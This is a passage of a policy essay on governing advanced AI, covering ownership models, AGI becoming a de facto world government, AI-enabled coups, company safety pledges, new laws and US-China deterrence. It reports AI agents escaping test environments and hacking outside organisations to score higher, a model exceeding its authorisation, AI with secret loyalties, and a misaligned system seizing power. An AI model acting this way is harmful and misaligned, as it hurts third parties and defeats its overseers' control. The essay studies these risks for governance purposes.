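Another common measure, the share held by the top 1 per cent, reverses the result. In the imagined national project, the best-off 1 per cent of the world's people would all be Americans with equal stakes, and together they would hold 1/4.2, or about 24 per cent, of the total. The richest 1 per cent now own almost half the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its stocks. Someone who worries mainly about how much a small group at the top holds should therefore prefer the national project, if Americans really did share it equally, an assumption Bostrom calls optimistic.

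The comparison also conflates money and control. Bostrom's estimate for shares describes who owns ordinary stock today, not who would have the votes in a company with class C shares, and founders and early investors own much of the existing AI companies. Control of a national project would be far more concentrated than 0.96 suggests, because a president would direct it on behalf of everyone else. As Bostrom notes, taxes on a company's profits would spread the money more widely than share ownership alone. But a national project could also give away some of its gains.

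His figures support shareholding over a national project, but not necessarily over a consortium. MacAskill's nine founding countries contain about 9 per cent of the world's people. If the consortium divided its equity equally among those people, which MacAskill does not propose, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91.

Under any of these arrangements, the poorest people would own very little. Bostrom acknowledges this but doubts that they would do better under a realistic alternative. He suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities buy shares for them, but those shares would be expensive once investors expected AGI to succeed. MacAskill's 10 per cent reserve avoids that problem, but it is small. Half of it would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, Nigeria, with nearly 3 per cent of the world's people, would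 receive about 0.17 per cent of the equity. On profits of $10 trillion a year, its share would be about $17 billion, or about $70 for each Nigerian.

### Property law and broken promises

Bostrom's main argument for a company is that people already understand how corporate ownership works. Courts have long experience with shares, boards and contracts, and many powerful people depend on these arrangements. A new international body might take years to set up, and its rules would face their first serious test when the stakes were highest.

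Bostrom argues that the United States has broken international promises more readily than it has taken private property. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War to continue atomic cooperation afterwards unless both countries chose to end it. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense. A treaty ratified by the Senate is safer, but Congress can override it with a later law. Foreign shareholders, by contrast, can sue in American courts under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

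One of his own examples weakens the contrast. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized the land in 1876 and 1877 after the discovery of gold. Property law did provide a remedy, but only a century later, when the Supreme Court awarded compensation under the Fifth Amendment in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown to about $2 billion, because they want the land.

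A state that had bought shares in an AI company to gain a say over superintelligence would object if the US government nationalized the company. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take a company as long as it pays compensation, but the money would not restore the state's vote.

Rival states have particular reason to doubt that their shares would be safe. An American president can freeze foreign assets in a crisis, and in 2022 Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Chinese officials would presumably consider this if offered a fifth of an American AGI company. Bostrom concedes that shares would not persuade rivals to abandon their own projects at present. He claims only that rivals with shares might race less urgently, and that a national project would give them no stake.

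A reader asked whether the model would work if the company were Chinese, since China protects investors less reliably. Bostrom answered that this makes the model less likely to come about in China but no less desirable. By his definition, a country that does not protect shareholders is not practising open global investment. His answer is consistent, but investors may not learn that a country fails to protect them until after a seizure.

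### Shareholders as overseers

Another reader objected that open global investment would give enormous wealth and influence to people who had made the world more dangerous. This reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to encourage another AI company. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules, but could still tax it, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion.

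Profit can also distort judgement, as it did when tobacco companies played down the harm from smoking. Bostrom answers that officials and the heads of charities misuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. One reason is limited liability, which means shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, while everyone else bears the rest of the damage. The problem is greater with catastrophes short of extinction, such as a pandemic started with a company's model, because extinction would kill the shareholders too. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance against such damage.

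A broader criticism is that Bostrom underrates greed and struggles for power, which have ruined many well-designed institutions. This is partly unfair, because his model offers powerful people a profit for leaving the company alone and so requires less goodwill than a CERN-style laboratory. But the same profit makes them poor overseers. A senator whose shares give him a reason to oppose nationalisation has the same reason to oppose an expensive safety rule. Bostrom sees wide share ownership among political and business leaders as protection for the company, but it also encourages regulatory capture. A law could forbid officials who regulate AI from owning the shares, though the company would lose some of that protection.

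He puts more weight on a double veto. The company could decline to release a system it thought dangerous, and the host government could forbid the release if the company misjudged. A national project has only one of these checks. But the government would have its own interest in allowing a release. A company with taxable profits of $1 trillion would owe it $210 billion a year at the American federal tax rate of 21 per cent, and the armed forces would want the technology too.

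Both vetoes also take time to use. Bostrom admits that regulators could not keep up with a very fast transition, any more than a general can run a battle by issuing regulations. The faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the few people in charge. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a standing oversight board. These would give more people a chance to notice a mistake, but the public would still have to trust people it had mostly not chosen for this purpose.

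### When the owner outgrows the law

Shareholders and regulators can control a company only while the state is stronger than the company. MacAskill and Hadshar's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) explains how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. The project's governing board would normally decide what the AI should value and whom it should obey. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other states and prevent anyone from catching up. It could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. Unlike the world authority in Bostrom's argument for surveillance, this one would come to power without any state's agreement.

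They consider this possible but not certain, because it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project needs outside help, such as a steady supply of new chips. They think a private company is the least likely to reach such a position, because its government has an army and can take the company over. But the possibility of a takeover also undermines open global investment. If officials step in as soon as the company becomes powerful enough, the shareholders' project will become a national one, set up in haste and without other countries.

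MacAskill and Hadshar would rather start with a coalition of democratic governments. Company boards weren't designed to govern political power, and a chief executive with an obedient AI might begin to ignore the board. In a coalition, the other governments could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each government would have a fixed share of the votes, so that a country couldn't gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

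They see less to gain from including every country. They count moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens as an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, and moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion as an improvement of only one. People in the excluded countries might not be reassured, since only the second step would give them a vote.

A few insiders could also use a project to seize power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. They could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed only them, or give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers failed to detect. They could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons until they were ready to act.

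*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends checking systems for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most capable ones. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. If an army divided its work equally among three companies, an insider who had corrupted one company's systems would control a third of the army's AI. If there were only one project, the insider would control all of it, whether the project belonged to a government, a consortium or a million shareholders. MacAskill's draft treaty would forbid the project from making its AI loyal to any one person or country, but inspectors would still have to detect hidden loyalties.

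Plotters who used AI to take over a country might not stay in charge. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that they would have to trust the AI with that power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

Bostrom and MacAskill both intend their arrangements to be temporary. Bostrom hopes that people with superintelligent advisers will later design something better, and MacAskill's treaty calls for permanent rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Intelsat's members could renegotiate because the United States still needed their cooperation, for instance in building ground stations, but a government or company that controlled superintelligence might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

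## Company pledges and the laws meant to back them

Staff at AI companies have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. Most frontier developers have published a policy on how they will decide. The best known is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

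In a safety policy, a company sets a capability threshold, describes a test for it and commits to what it will do if a model crosses it. Suppose the threshold is the ability to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. Testers could give the model to one group of volunteers and only a search engine to another, then have experts mark both groups' plans. If the group with the model did much better, the company would have to add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model. It couldn't go ahead with the model until those safeguards were ready.

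Companies make these choices early because staff will find it harder to be strict once a model is finished and customers are waiting for it. They still have to use judgement when test results are unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. A company under more pressure might have decided that the same uncertain results allowed it to carry on without them.

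### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to holding back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, the situation in which Bostrom thought a leader could wait.

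Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, with no way to free itself.

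A reasonable argument for the revision is that a rule forcing a company to stop gives its staff a motive to decide that a model has not quite reached the threshold. A company that may continue anyway has less reason to fudge the result. Critics can answer that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Stopping hurts most when rivals are close behind, and the new version releases Anthropic from the promise in that case.

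Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and reviews by outsiders. Anthropic therefore has to explain itself, but it can publish a worrying report and still release the model. It also rewrites the policy often. The changelog in the July edition lists four versions in the 29 months before the February revision, then five, starting with that revision, in four and a half months. Some changes may be minor, but outsiders have to keep checking which promises are still in force.

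### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

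Besides OpenAI's accident, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) covers similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. One of the later admissions concerned an Australian government website (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), and Australia learned of the breach only after a delay. A hacked organisation can't change its passwords or warn its users until it knows what has happened.

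The staff made ordinary mistakes. They wrongly believed that a test was sealed off, and they had no check in place to catch the error quickly. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He has not yet had to prove these claims in court.

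We can't use these numbers to rank companies by safety. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and publishing them gives prosecutors evidence. Aviation regulators faced the same problem. Since 1976, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA's confidential reporting system have usually escaped a penalty. AI developers might report more if they had similar protection, though lawmakers would need to exclude reckless conduct, as the aviation scheme excludes crimes and accidents.

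### The pauses that followed

Neither company had a binding promise to pause, yet both did.

| Who stopped, and when | What they stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training of frontier models | Two weeks | The July attack |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
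| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests. Anthropic said no particular incident had caused its delay. Its staff had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). It had also moved some staff to alignment, security and safeguards and planned to move another 100, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

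The pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. They seem to have resulted from fear rather than from the written policies. Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society had time to prepare, and described the July attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing faults it had found in its own systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards,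 but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, whereas an aviation regulator would normally want to inspect a repair before the plane flew again.

### A letter from the people building it

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signers at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) gave a higher count the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

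The signers wanted the means to slow down in case people later decided to. Their statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. It does not require the signers or the government to do anything. OpenAI supported the effort as a company, but its own statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

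It makes sense for companies to ask someone else to restrain them if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would prefer that all of them slowed down, yet each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. A promise to slow down if everyone else does is worth making only if someone can check who is keeping it. Anthropic's revised policy depends on the same check, which is missing, and Anthropic has little reason to wait while it cannot tell whether its rivals would.

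### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to provide that check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside every frontier developer, with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

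Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would admit them too. The companies would need government help with some of the rest of the plan, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

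At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before training advanced models or deploying them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would be required to have outside evaluators. A new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics considered this too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts.

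The waiting period is the most novel of the five ideas. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Suppose each model does much of the work of building the next, so that the time per generation falls from 90 days to 30 and then to 5. The number of generations per year would be as follows.

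| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A mandatory wait delays developers little while people do most of the development work, but it matters more as that work speeds up. With a 90-day wait, developers could produce only about four generations a year, even if they could build each one instantly. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, which would not leave people much time to study each one. A developer could still make a very large improvement in a single generation, because the rule limits only the number of generations. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as safety research, which is hard because a method for understanding a model can also help someone make it more capable.

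Anthropic can't impose any of this on its competitors. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Six people inside Anthropic

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms on which METR's evaluators arrived at Anthropic in October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can remove details in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

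Those terms are better than what METR had before. Its staff worked from outside Anthropic on the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. They read five passages left out of the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. People working inside the company can ask to see a document that nobody thought to mention. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

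According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its use of six independent evaluators to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

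Bank examiners have also found problems without getting them fixed in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review concluded that the supervisors had missed how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the faults they did find. They had the legal power to compel the bank to act, whereas METR can only publish and depends on Anthropic's continuing consent for its access.

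Evaluators make mistakes too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. It also works inside OpenAI, so a kind of fault that its methods miss may go undetected at both companies. OpenAI has reduced this risk by signing up three more organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study different things. Apollo, for instance, will look for models that secretly work against their developers.

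### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to monitor their models and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of results.

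If the auditor and the board read only the internal team's report, a mistake in it will pass through every layer of review. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories said they would meet regularly to work out standards.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties of its own. But American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might be sued. Earlier promises that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023 had similar gaps. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of those promises involved outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

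This time the government has at least set dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to judge the auditor's competence.

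A separate order that Trump signed in June lets companies submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it with the compulsory scheme he revoked when he returned to office. Careful companies will probably use the new scheme, but because it is voluntary, careless ones can skip it.

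### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents to the state. They may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report it.

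SB 53 in effect makes a company's own promises enforceable, but only until the company changes them. A developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a company from dropping a promise to pause. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Separate documents need not be dishonest, since lawyers will not want every ambition to be enforceable, but the state can then hold the company only to the more cautious promises in the compliance framework.

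SB 53's reporting rule also has gaps. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test meant to provoke deception. A developer could argue that an agent which broke into a website and hurt nobody fell outside both definitions. The report also goes to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, not to the organisation the agent attacked.

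New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. California has passed laws about auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Until those audits begin, the most thorough outside checks on frontier developers will be voluntary. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

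The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

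The maximum fines differ even more than the duties. The last column shows how long a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in the amount of each fine.

| Law | Largest fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10 minutes, then half an hour |
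| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

Even eighty violations, each fined at California's maximum, would cost such a company only about 14 hours' revenue. Its directors may worry less about the fine than about the publicity of a trial and the documents that a court can make the company hand over.

The EU has applied its AI laws more slowly than it planned. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Companies had complained that the technical standards were not ready. The delay has little effect on the rules for frontier models, which are separate, but it shows that officials struggle to prepare detailed rules on time. Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, and the Commission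 did not announce an agreement on access to it until 1 June, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### Who writes the rules and who pays the auditors

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, and Amodei acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this accusation. He says that regulating developers who can afford large legal teams lets those developers write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that the essay discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the regulators who could switch it off.

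The charge that regulation keeps others out is weak against SB 53, because start-ups with revenue below $500 million are exempt from its heaviest duties. It would be stronger against a licence that every developer needed. But an industry can also influence a law by weakening it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither requirement. The weaker law doesn't prove capture, since Newsom had his own objections and took advice from academic experts.

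Defenders of industry involvement reply that legislators who have never seen a training run could easily demand a test nobody can perform, or set a limit that makes no sense a year later. That is a good reason to ask developers how tests work, but not to let them decide what counts as a pass or choose the examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the choice of examiner matters. Factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published their results in 2013, worked with the state regulator to change the system for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from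 a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

A government could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a fee and appointing the auditors itself. Assigning them at random would be harder, because few organisations can assess a frontier model, and developers would object to sharing secrets with people who might audit a competitor next. Repeating the measurements would also be less informative than it is for smoke, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. The official who appointed the auditors could favour friendly ones, so someone would have to check the official. Courts, journalists and rival evaluators could do some of that if the government published its choices and their results.

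Federal legislation could strengthen the state laws or replace them. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks the prospects for a federal law will improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although Trump could still veto a bill. A White House proposal from March would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes using it to shield companies from lawsuits. If Congress adopted a weak standard that overrode the states, developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

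## Deterrence and talks between the United States and China

American laws can restrain American developers but not a Chinese state project, so each country's willingness to slow down depends partly on the other. Under the MIRI treaty, the two governments would lead a halt together and inspect each other's data centres, but neither is close to accepting this. Even without the trust such a treaty requires, each government can threaten to disrupt the other's most dangerous projects, and the two can agree to warn each other when something goes wrong.

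Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for deterrence through threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. They expect any rival great power to disrupt the project before that happens, through covert interference or a cyberattack if possible, and by damaging data centres if necessary. A state that expects this has less reason to try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

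The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before a rival has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A recursion could give one country an unbeatable lead or end with nobody in control, so even the allies of the country attempting it would have reason to object.

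MAIM works only if a state can see a rival's bid for dominance, can stop it, and can convince the rival that it would.

### Misread signals

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country can watch the other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is harder to spot. Senior American officials professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than the leading American models. American analysts could miss a real bid for dominance in the same way, or they could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake that for a bid.

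Suppose a rival makes a real bid in one year out of twenty, and an intelligence service detects 90 per cent of them but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, the service would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong.

Leaders might act on such an alarm anyway. If they think a rival's domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would cause, sabotage seems worthwhile once the chance of a real bid for domination exceeds 10 per cent. Leaders who fear superintelligence more would need less evidence to act.

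Each side also knows that the other may reason this way. Arnold describes a spiral in which a government attacks because it expects an attack on its own project. Spying could add to the tension, because a spy who can find out how advanced a laboratory is may also be able to steal its methods. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false evidence that its own project is behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that misread signals are a danger in any race to superintelligence, even without MAIM. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with mild interference, discuss red lines and accept inspections. Starting with mild interference would limit the damage from a false alarm, since a state can apologise more easily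 for a spoiled training run than for a missile strike. But inspections need both governments' consent, so the more stable versions of MAIM depend on some of the cooperation that rivals find difficult.

### Threats that invite retaliation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country, which could rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a country could not easily put them underground. Protecting the buildings would also take time and money away from research.

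Even a successful saboteur might have to strike repeatedly. If each operation delayed a project by three months, a three-year delay would take twelve operations. If each had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war through all twelve would be 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects very well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. A developer that took this advice too far could leave its models open to theft.

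The victim might also hit back. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, they would ignore a Chinese threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise red line. No cyberattack has brought down the American power grid, even though rivals do not know exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about red lines, but if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it could also protect American data centres.

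A vague red line is also riskier when a rival can approach it gradually. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a laboratory might have AI do a quarter of its research, then half, then nearly all of it. A country that had tolerated each earlier step would find it hard to explain why the next one justified sabotage.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND raised another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A threatened country loses its project whether it gives the project up or carries on until somebody disables it, so it may carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed such a country or steered it towards less risky methods, which is a more modest aim than preventing the bid.

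Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, would rather reduce the fear of coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. A government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to act on doubtful evidence. But Chinese analysts might see a more resilient American AI industry as preparation for a bid that sabotage could not stop. Frelinger and Mueller also do not try to slow the race, so their strategy offers little protection if the winner loses control of its system.

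### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because China saw the dialogue largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the United States saw it as a specialised discussion of security risks.

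Later that year, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.

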